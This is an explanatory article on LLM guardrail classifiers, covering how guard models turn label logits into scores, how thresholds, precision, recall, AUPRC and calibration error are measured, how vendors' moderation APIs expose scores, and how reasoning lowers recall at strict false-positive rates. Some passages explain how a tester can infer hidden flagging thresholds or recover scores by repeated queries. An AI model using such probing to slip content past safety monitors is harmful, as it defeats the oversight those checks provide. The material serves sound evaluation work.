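# Safe/Unsafe Guardrail Classifiers: Scores, Thresholds, Calibration and Reporting

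## How a guardrail classifier reaches its verdict

A guardrail classifier is a model that judges whether a text breaks a content policy. It works alongside a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chat assistants, and checks the prompt (usually a user's message), the LLM's response, or both. For each text, it returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers also call these classifiers guard models or guards.

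LLM developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding phrasings (jailbreaks) that get around this training. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue for guard models because a separate check can still work when the LLM fails to refuse.

### Where the classifier sits and what a flag sets off

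A classifier in front of the LLM can reject a harmful request before the LLM answers, but it cannot check the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a vendor's technical report on a guard for responses, gives the example of a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into a synthesis route. Only a check on the output can catch that. A harmful request can also get a harmless response, as when a request for arson techniques is met with a refusal or an account of how fire investigators work. According to the report, most production systems now have guards on both input and output, though it gives no count.

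The application determines what happens after a flag. It may refuse the prompt, cut off the response, show a warning, log the event and let the conversation continue, or hand the request to another model. Anthropic uses the last option for its model Claude Fable 5. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows developers how to detect a block and pass the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. If users switch off the automatic handover, a blocked request pauses the conversation, according to an Anthropic help page. For Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, some higher-risk requests go to a weaker model and others get no answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

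Users do not always learn that a classifier has flagged something. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made the fallback visible for requests about frontier LLM development after researchers complained. A flag may also only trigger a second check. *PGuard* (2026), a guard for models that handle images as well as text, uses a fast classifier to score all traffic and passes only the flagged content to a separate model that reasons about it.

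### One prompt, step by step

Most people who send the prompt "How can I open a locked front door without the key?" are locked out of their own home, but a burglar could send the same words.

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, is the historical example of how a language model classifies such a prompt. To build it, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (*Llama Guard*, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a general-purpose LLM, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard's input has four parts: the policy, which is a numbered list of categories describing what each forbids and allows; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation; and the output format. The model must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", the codes of the violated categories on the second.

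The relevant category for the locked door is criminal planning, which in Llama Guard's policy includes statements that could help people carry out specific crimes such as theft. Read literally, that covers advice on locks. The verdict therefore depends partly on the policy's wording, and whoever writes the policy can change verdicts without changing the model. To teach the model to judge only by the categories in its input, Inan and colleagues deleted the violated categories from the policy in some training examples and changed the label to "safe". Anthropic has also used rule changes to adjust a live product. It released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, and says its staff then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to allow benign uses.

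With policy and prompt in place, the model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token it could write next (a token is a word or a piece of a word). The higher the logit, the likelier the token. Only two of these numbers matter here. Suppose that "safe" gets 2.1 and "unsafe" gets 1.6: the model leans towards "safe", but not by much. To turn the pair into a score between 0 and 1, one takes the exponential of each and divides the "unsafe" part by the sum:

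score = e^1.6 / (e^2.1 + e^1.6) = 4.95 / (8.17 + 4.95) ≈ 0.38

Liu and colleagues use this normalisation over the label tokens to study existing guards, and Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, build a configurable guardrail platform on it. Finally, the classifier compares the score with a threshold. The verdict is "unsafe" if the score is at or above the threshold and "safe" otherwise. Wang and Li offer three presets, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With the same policy and model, the question about the door gets an "unsafe" verdict at 0.3 but a "safe" one at 0.5 or 0.7.

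An operator can also ignore the score, let the model write its first word and act on that. This does not avoid a threshold. Dividing the formula through by its numerator gives

score = 1 / (1 + e^(logit of "safe" − logit of "unsafe"))

which equals 0.5 when the two logits are equal and exceeds 0.5 when "unsafe" has the higher one. Taking the likelier of the two tokens therefore amounts to a threshold of 0.5, a value that comes from the arithmetic of two options and takes no account of what a mistake would cost. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting a guard to a local language setting, describes this as the normal condition of LLM-based guards: they emit a label at a fixed threshold and expose no range of scores.

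### Current open guards

Meta's Llama Guard is now in its fourth generation, which has 12 billion parameters according to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models. Other developers have kept the basic design but changed parts of it. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) asks a small model a yes/no question about the content, normalises the logits of "yes" and "no", and applies a threshold of 0.5 to the result. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the first token the model outputs stands for a risk category, and the model also gives a probability for every category token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* checks both inputs and responses and accepts images as well as text.

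| Guard | Parameters | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | label |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | label |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | score |
| Qwen3Guard (generative version) | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | one of three labels |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 billion | reasoning, then label |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 billion | label |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | score |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 or 8 billion | category, with an explanation on request |
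| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | probability at every token of a response |

HaloGuard 2.0 differs most from Llama Guard, because it has to judge a response while the LLM is still writing it. A single threshold would flag responses over isolated spikes, so Lenin and colleagues set two. The guard flags a response as soon as the probability of "unsafe" reaches 0.975 once or 0.70 twice in a row, and the verdict then stays "unsafe". PGuard also works token by token and has a separate threshold for each category, with different settings for prompts and responses, so one guard can contain a dozen thresholds even though it returns a one-word verdict.

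### Counting the mistakes

To judge a threshold, a tester needs many items whose correct labels are already known. Suppose that human reviewers have labelled 1,000 prompts and found 100 of them unsafe, and that a classifier with some fixed threshold produces these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged as unsafe | Passed as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |
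| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe items that the classifier flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are unsafe, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. F1, the headline figure in most guard papers, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 71%.

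A threshold's operating point on a given dataset consists of its false-positive rate and recall. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for Bangla-language models, therefore sets two thresholds, 0.43 for its experiments and 0.35 for higher-recall deployments.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of prompts that are unsafe. Suppose the same classifier runs at the same operating point on a service where 1 prompt in 100 is unsafe. Out of 10,000 prompts, it still catches 80 of the 100 unsafe ones, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 495. Precision drops to 14% and F1 to 24%. F1 on a benchmark where half the items are unsafe is therefore a poor predictor of F1 on live traffic.

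Some measures do not require a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Another such measure is AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Inan and colleagues report that Llama Guard reaches an AUPRC of 0.945 on their own test prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on prevalence, since random guessing gives a value about equal to the share of unsafe items. Nearly half of the items in the Llama Guard dataset are unsafe, so the gap between the two figures may partly reflect prevalence rather than skill.

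### Ranking, calibration and the threshold

A classifier's scores can rank items well without being good probabilities. If the scores are calibrated, about 80% of the items that score 0.8 should be unsafe. A classifier that ranks well and is calibrated still needs a sensible threshold. Suppose a team wants as few wrong verdicts as possible and tries three classifiers on the same six prompts (all scores invented).

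| Prompt | Correct label | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 2 | unsafe | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| 3 | unsafe | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 4 | safe | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 5 | safe | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 6 | safe | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Threshold | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Classifier A ranks prompts poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.67. It scores one unsafe prompt 0.33, below a safe one at 0.67. Its scores are still calibrated, since two of the three prompts at 0.67 are unsafe, as is one of the three at 0.33. Its threshold is also the best available, because it produces two errors and any threshold that would change a verdict produces three.

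Classifier B scores every unsafe prompt above every safe one, and a threshold of 0.5 separates them without error. But its scores shouldn't be read as probabilities, because prompts that score around 0.65 are always unsafe and prompts that score around 0.35 are always safe.

C ranks the prompts perfectly, as B does, and its scores match the outcomes to within a few points. But its threshold is 0.99, so it lets all three unsafe prompts through.

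Six prompts are far too few to measure calibration, but real guards can show the same pattern as B. Liu and colleagues tested WildGuard, an open guard with 7 billion parameters, on prompts disguised by attackers' methods. Its F1 was 92.8%, but its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 34.9%. An operator might have been satisfied with the verdicts, but the scores would have been unreliable for deciding which prompts a person should review.

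The faults also need different repairs. C needs only a new threshold, which is a one-line configuration change. B needs a formula that rescales its scores. If the formula preserves their order, the AUROC doesn't change, but the threshold has to be adjusted to match the new scores. A needs a better model or a better policy text, because neither of the other repairs can put its prompts in the right order.

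The verdict discards the score, which makes a guardrail harder to configure or test. Prompts that score 0.51 and 0.99 can receive the same label, and users can't tell from the label why the threshold was set where it was. Of the eleven guards in the overview by Calvi and colleagues, eight return a label and three return a score. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure moderation service, they could not compute AUPRC for the latter two because neither provided a probability, so they used precision, recall and F1 instead.

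## Getting a usable score out of the classifier

A tester who runs the guard on their own hardware can read the score directly, but one who uses it through a company's interface sees only what the company returns. That may be a decimal number, one of a few levels or only the verdict.

### Open weights

Anyone can download the parameters (weights) of an open guard such as Llama Guard and compute the score from its logits, as with the question about the locked door. Some software reports log-probabilities instead, the natural logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. Raising e to the power of a log-probability gives back the probability p, and the normalisation becomes

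score = p("unsafe") / (p("unsafe") + p("safe"))

Log-probabilities give the same score as logits, because the model converts logits to probabilities by dividing their exponentials by a common sum, which cancels in the score. Suppose "safe" has a log-probability of −0.51 and "unsafe" has −1.20. Their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, and the remaining 0.10 belongs to other tokens. The score is 0.30 / (0.60 + 0.30), or about 0.33.

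The tester has to read the logits for "Safe" and "Unsafe" at the position where the label belongs. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used a fixed answer format. It prefilled the answer up to the label and read the two logits for the next token, so the model didn't have to generate the answer. The two probabilities usually summed to almost 1, so renormalising them changed little.

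*TWGuard* uses a shortcut that needs only the log-probability of the token the guard outputs. If that token has probability p, the score is p for "unsafe" and 1 − p for "safe". In the example above, the guard outputs "safe" and the shortcut gives 0.40 instead of 0.33, because it counts the probability of all other tokens towards "unsafe". The two methods agree when the labels take up nearly all the probability. Otherwise, a threshold chosen with one method may not suit scores from the other.

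Either method lets a tester draw a precision-recall curve for a guard that only writes labels. Here are six prompts with invented log-probabilities, scored by the shortcut:

| Prompt | Correct label | Guard writes | Log-probability | p | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | unsafe | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | safe | unsafe | −0.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | unsafe | safe | −0.51 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
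| 4 | unsafe | safe | −0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | safe | safe | −0.11 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 6 | safe | safe | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The guard's own labels flag prompts 1 and 2, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 33%. But the two unsafe prompts it missed scored higher than the two safe prompts it passed, so a threshold of 0.20 would flag the first four prompts and raise precision to 75% and recall to 100%. Computing precision and recall with each score from 0.95 down to 0.02 as the threshold gives the whole precision-recall curve.

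TWGuard plots precision-recall curves for 665 Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3, the model it started from, caught 56% of the unsafe prompts with a precision of 84%. Those two figures don't show whether a lower threshold would have caught the rest without many false flags. The area under the curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, was 0.654. Since that is far below 84%, a lower threshold would probably have raised recall but also flagged many safe prompts. Fine-tuning on Taiwanese data raised the AUPRC to 0.970, so the guard now ranks the prompts better, which a change of threshold alone could not achieve. The curves for two training variants also dipped slightly at the high-threshold end, where a few safe prompts had some of the highest scores. Labels alone would not distinguish these prompts from other false positives.

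### Scores beside a flag

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free API that checks text and images. For each item, the API returns an overall true/false flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not.

With labelled data, a developer can draw a curve for each category and choose new thresholds. The interface does not return the thresholds OpenAI uses for its own flags. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one contributor asks the company to add them to the response. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but no thresholds. If each flag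 depends only on whether the category's score reaches a fixed threshold, a tester can narrow down that threshold by finding the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged one. The war film's scores alone would put the violence threshold at 0.86 or below and the graphic violence threshold above 0.38.

A developer also has to turn the 13 scores into one decision. Mozilla.ai's wrapper around OpenAI's interface, documented in *OpenAI Moderation*, takes the highest of the 13 as the overall score. It rejects an item if that score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default, or if OpenAI has flagged the item. Changing the threshold can therefore make the check stricter than OpenAI's, but not more lenient. A developer who raises it to 0.9 to get fewer rejections will still reject every item OpenAI flags.

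A harmful item can still score 0 if a category doesn't cover its type of input. Seven of the categories in OpenAI's model, including hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text, so an image without text scores 0 in all seven. A separate field lists which inputs each category's score applies to. When an LLM streams its response to the user piece by piece, the scores arrive only after the response is finished, too late to stop it midway.

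It is also unclear whether the scores are probabilities. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, quotes an OpenAI warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's current guide has no such warning and describes the scores as the model's confidence, while Mozilla.ai's documentation calls them calibrated. A developer who needs probabilities has to check the scores against labelled data.

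### A few levels instead of a score

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers two interfaces to the guardrails in Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The older one, ApplyGuardrail, returns an overall action and an assessment from each filter. Each content filter reports its confidence as NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*. In June 2026, AWS added InvokeGuardrailChecks, promoting its numeric scores and custom thresholds in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). AWS's *Concepts* explains that the new interface doesn't block anything and leaves that decision to the developer's application. Its scores for harmful content and prompt attacks can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, according to AWS's *Score definitions*.

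Microsoft's Foundry guardrails grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. An older Microsoft notice, the *Public Preview* of Azure AI Content Safety, numbers these levels 0, 2, 4 and 6. The documentation of LangWatch, a platform for evaluating LLM applications, also lists a finer output that uses the full range from 0 to 7.

Six values leave room for only five useful thresholds, since a threshold of 0 flags everything. Suppose a service with Bedrock's six values tests 10,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe prompts and gets these (invented) results:

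| Flag at or above | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.5% | 65% |
| 0.4 | 3.0% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% | 90% |

If the service can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, it has to flag at 0.8 and accept a recall of 45%. The interface merges the prompts at 0.6 into one group. A finer score might separate them by how suspicious they are, and the service could then flag only the more suspicious ones.

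A third label in an open guard also gives the operator a choice of operating points, though a smaller one. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label gives two, depending on whether the operator treats such prompts as safe or unsafe. On the Taiwanese prompts, *TWGuard* reports that Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate is 3.9% when "controversial" counts as unsafe, about three times the rate when it counts as safe.

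Levels from different companies may also measure different things. In AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig*, HIGH means that a statement very likely belongs to the category, while Microsoft's "high" means that the content is severe. A mild but unmistakable insult could be HIGH on AWS's scale and low on Microsoft's. Bedrock's newer interface has a "severity score", but AWS defines it as how strongly the content matches the check's criteria.

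The same score may not mean the same thing in two languages. Jinno (2026), in *[Update] InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, compared five English sentences with Japanese equivalents, and four scored lower in Japanese. "People like you do not deserve respect" got 0.6 for insults in English and 0.2 in Japanese, so a threshold of 0.4 would flag only the English version. Five pairs are too few to generalize from, but a developer can repeat the test in an afternoon.

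### Only a verdict

An outside auditor who tests a guardrail through the product it protects may see only whether a message gets through. With labelled items, they can still measure recall, precision and the false-positive rate at the one threshold in use, but not AUROC, AUPRC or calibration, which require scores.

Repetition can recover some of the score if the guard's answers vary. LLMs can choose their next token at random, in proportion to the tokens' probabilities. A guard that works this way and answers only "safe" or "unsafe" will write "unsafe" with a probability equal to its score. The tester sends the same message n times and takes the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the estimate, with a standard error of

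√(score × (1 − score) / n)

The question about the locked door had a score of 0.38, so ten repetitions give a standard error of 0.15, and anywhere from two to six "unsafe" verdicts would be unsurprising. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 2,400 repetitions of this one message. The estimate is also poor near the top of the scale, where strict thresholds lie. A message with a score of 0.95 gets ten "unsafe" verdicts out of ten in about 60% of tests, and then looks the same as one with a score of 0.999. If the guard always picks the likelier token, every repetition gives the same verdict, so repeating the message adds no information.

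For a guard that answers immediately, agreement over repeated samples is a noisy estimate of the token probability and takes more compute to obtain. For a guard that reasons first, agreement could add information, because each run may follow a different line of reasoning, while the token probability reflects only one. Chegini and colleagues cite work by Kirchhof and others in which reasoning alone did not reliably show a model's uncertainty and repeated sampling was necessary.

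### Confidence in words

A tester can also ask the guard to state its confidence. Chegini and colleagues had Qwen's QwQ-32B classify items from nine safety datasets and rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They compared this number with the score from the label tokens in the same setting, measuring recall with the threshold set to keep the false-positive rate at or below 1%. They chose such a low rate because most users are harmless, and a guard that blocks one harmless query in ten drives them away.

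QwQ-32B normally reasons at length before it answers. With reasoning switched off, recall at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 30.6% with the token score and 10.0% with the stated confidence. On five of the nine datasets, recall with the stated confidence was zero. The gap was widest on XSTest, a set of responses used to find guards that flag too much, where recall with the token score reached 94.9%.

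The two kinds of score ranked the items similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean the same order), so the stated numbers were informative. Chegini and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of values that the model uses when it states its confidence. Suppose that 2% of the safe items get the verdict "unsafe" with a confidence of 100. Flagging everything at 100 breaks the 1% limit, and there is no higher threshold, so the classifier can stay within the limit only by flagging nothing. A service that returns coarse levels has the same problem if too many safe items fall in its top level.

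With reasoning switched on, the stated confidence improved to 15.5% and the token score fell to 16.8%. The stated confidence was now better on three of the nine datasets. The token score therefore has a large advantage only when the guard answers without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues did not test agreement over repeated samples, so we can't rank all three kinds of score from their study.

### What reasoning does to the score

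Some recent guards, such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard, reason about an item before labeling it, which usually improves accuracy. To test whether reasoning also helps when false positives must be rare, Chegini and colleagues ran each model on the same data with and without reasoning.

Five of the models were ordinary LLMs: Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers switched off reasoning in these three by inserting an empty reasoning block before the answer. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a safety classifier on about 128,000 labelled examples with written reasoning. The test prompts came from ToxicChat, OpenAI's moderation set, Aegis and WildGuard, and the test responses from HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuard.

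With reasoning on and the default threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned classifier had an accuracy of 80.6% and a recall of 76.9%, but it also flagged 15.3% of the safe items. Raising the threshold until it flagged only 1% of them cut recall to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% without reasoning at the same false-positive rate. The gap was smaller at a false-positive rate of 5%, where recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without. Recall dropped most on the XSTest responses, where the classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of the unsafe ones at the default threshold but none at a 1% false-positive rate. Without reasoning, it still caught 78.2% at that rate.

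| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
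| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

(QwQ-32B's recall differs from the figures in the comparison with stated confidence because the prompt there also asked for a confidence.)

Recall at the strict setting was lower with reasoning for every model, by 2 to 26 percentage points. The widely quoted drop from 40.0% to 13.8% is the largest of the nine, and fine-tuning accounts for most of it. The same Llama model lost only 2 points before fine-tuning.

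Part of the accuracy gain from reasoning probably comes from the default threshold. Accuracy depends on the threshold, and 0.5 may suit one mode better than the other. Without reasoning, the fine-tuned classifier had lower accuracy but ranked the items better, with an AUROC of 0.884 against 0.855 with reasoning.

Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to how reasoning changes the scores. Without reasoning, many scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and mistakes tend to fall in that range. Reasoning pushes most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of items the classifier gets wrong. The researchers tracked this shift by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the label probabilities. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. When safe items score 0.99, only a threshold above 0.99 avoids flagging them, and the classifier then misses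 every unsafe item that scored 0.97.

Reasoning does harm when it moves safe items above unsafe ones in the score ranking. Extreme scores alone would do no harm, because a higher threshold corrects for any change that preserves the ranking. The plots of the score distributions support this explanation, since more safe items reach the far upper end when the model reasons. The averaged token-by-token curves are weaker evidence because they cover only safe items that ended up with an "unsafe" verdict. Some of their upward movement is therefore due to selection.

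Reasoning corrects many mistakes. Without it, Llama-3-8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items at the default threshold. With it, the model cleared 705 of these but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453 false positives. This helps operators who can accept the false-positive rate at the default threshold. Getting a much lower rate requires raising the threshold enough to clear most of the remaining 453, but those items have extreme scores.

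The same trade-off appeared, with exceptions, in a second task, where models judged whether an answer was faithful to its source documents. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a false-positive rate of 1%. With reasoning, its false-positive rate was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so the threshold hardly had to change. The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning is worse for guards in general, and its newest models date from 2025. *TWGuard* provides a small sign that the problem persists, since GPT-OSS-Safeguard had the highest false-positive rate of the guards tested on the Taiwanese prompts, 7.0%. But that rate is for its default verdicts and doesn't measure its recall at a stricter threshold.

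Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to answer "unsafe" only when it was at least a given percentage certain. On ToxicChat, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, still below its recall without reasoning.

The second remedy, which they favour, is to run the model in both modes and average the two scores. A safe prompt that scores 0.99 with reasoning and 0.40 without gets 0.70, while an unsafe prompt that scores 0.99 and 0.85 gets 0.92, so a threshold can separate them again. On CovidQA, averaging gave a recall of 79.2%, better than either mode alone. It helped less on the safety datasets. For the five ordinary LLMs, its accuracy was above that of the better mode or within about a point of it, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate was within about three points, above or below, of the recall without reasoning.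 A service that must keep false positives that low could get nearly the same recall by leaving reasoning off, and would use less compute on every message.

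## Checking and correcting the score's calibration

A score that ranks items well is enough to set a threshold. To estimate how many flags will be wrong, or how much harm will pass unflagged, an operator also needs the score to be calibrated. Checking calibration takes labelled data and some arithmetic.

### Drawing a reliability diagram

The labelled items should come from outside the guard's training and tuning data, ideally as a random sample of the traffic it will face. An operator who also wants to correct the scores should split the sample, fit the correction on one part and test it on the other. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the training, correction and test data all come from the same distribution. That assumption often fails for guards because attackers keep changing their prompts and public benchmarks differ from real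 traffic.

The operator then sorts the items into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and computes each bin's average score and the share of its items that are unsafe. Plotting the unsafe share against the average score gives a reliability diagram. The points of a calibrated guard lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means that fewer items in that bin are unsafe than the scores suggest. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many items each bin holds, so it helps to print the counts beside it.

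Most published measurements use confidence instead of the score. Confidence is the probability that the guard assigns to its own verdict at a threshold of 0.5. It equals the score for an "unsafe" verdict and 1 minus the score for a "safe" verdict, so an item that scores 0.10 is a "safe" verdict with a confidence of 0.90. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5. It is compared with accuracy, the share of verdicts in the bin that are correct.

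### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, N is the number of all items, and the sum runs over the bins. Suppose a guard judges 1,000 prompts, 700 safe and 300 unsafe, with these (invented) results in three bins:

| Confidence | Average confidence | Correct, all items | Gap | Correct, safe items | Correct, unsafe items |
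|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 0.60 | 55 of 100 | 0.05 | 42 of 60 | 13 of 40 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 0.75 | 130 of 200 | 0.10 | 112 of 140 | 18 of 60 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 0.97 | 595 of 700 | 0.12 | 485 of 500 | 110 of 200 |

ECE = 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.109, or 10.9%

The last two columns allow the same calculation for each class. If the average confidence in each bin is the same for both classes, the ECE is 1.9% for the safe prompts and 40.7% for the unsafe ones. When this guard is confident about an unsafe prompt, it is wrong almost half the time, which is hard to see from the overall ECE.

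Even a perfectly calibrated guard has nonzero split figures. For example, one in five of the items it scores 0.8 is safe, and each of those is a mistake made with a confidence of 0.8. A high figure for one class shows where the guard makes its confident mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the scores are miscalibrated.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs used as content moderators, reports an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, which flags too much. Its ECE was 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on benign ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall ECE, at 12.7%, but it also missed the most harmful items.

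### What ECE can miss

The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) compared correction methods on image classifiers and found that their ranking changed drastically with the way calibration was measured. One reason is that modern classifiers are nearly always confident, so the top one or two bins determine the result. Bins with equal numbers of items spread the weight more evenly, and *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, cites evidence that they also give a less biased estimate.

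Calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 50 verdicts with a confidence of 0.85, all correct, and 50 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 40 are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.90, so the gap is zero, although each half is off by 0.15. The same can happen when a guard is overconfident in one language and underconfident in another, or when overconfident "unsafe" verdicts share a bin with underconfident "safe" ones. Binning by score instead of confidence separates the two kinds of verdict.

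Small samples have the opposite effect and make a well-calibrated guard look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated guard gives ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.8, eight should be correct, but seven or nine would be unsurprising. The gap between accuracy and confidence averages about 0.10. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance gaps add up across bins instead of canceling out. With 1,000 verdicts in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about 0.01. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) recommends no fixed number of bins, because the number that gives the least bias grows with the sample size.

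ECE doesn't measure ranking either. On a test set where 10% of the items are unsafe, a guard that scores every item 0.10 has an ECE of zero but catches nothing. Many papers therefore add a measure that also rewards separating unsafe items from safe ones. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the label, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the guard gave the correct label. NLL penalizes confident mistakes most, because p is then close to zero.

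### How well calibrated guards are

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of guard models' calibration, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They tested nine open guards from 2023 and 2024 on twelve public benchmarks, taking scores from the label tokens and grouping them into 15 bins. All nine guards can judge responses, and six can also judge prompts.

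All the tested classifiers were miscalibrated. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set. The classifiers were usually overconfident. On the test prompts of WildGuardMix, which contains both safe and unsafe items, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90%. Yet Llama Guard 3 missed 34.9% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 4.4% of the safe ones.

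Calibration was worse on prompts disguised by attack methods, where ECE ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for the first Llama Guard. WildGuard's ECE is odd because its F1 was 92.8%, which means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, whatever the mix of safe and unsafe prompts. A guard that is only ever overconfident can't have an ECE above its error rate, because confidence can't exceed 100%. So at least part of the 34.9% must come from underconfidence, unless the ECE and F1 were calculated from different verdicts. Liu and colleagues' reliability diagrams cover other datasets, so the cause remains unknown.

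They also found that calibration depends on which LLM wrote the response. On answers to the disguised prompts, WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for responses from Koala. Each of these subsets has only 33 to 69 responses, so chance probably accounts for some of the spread.

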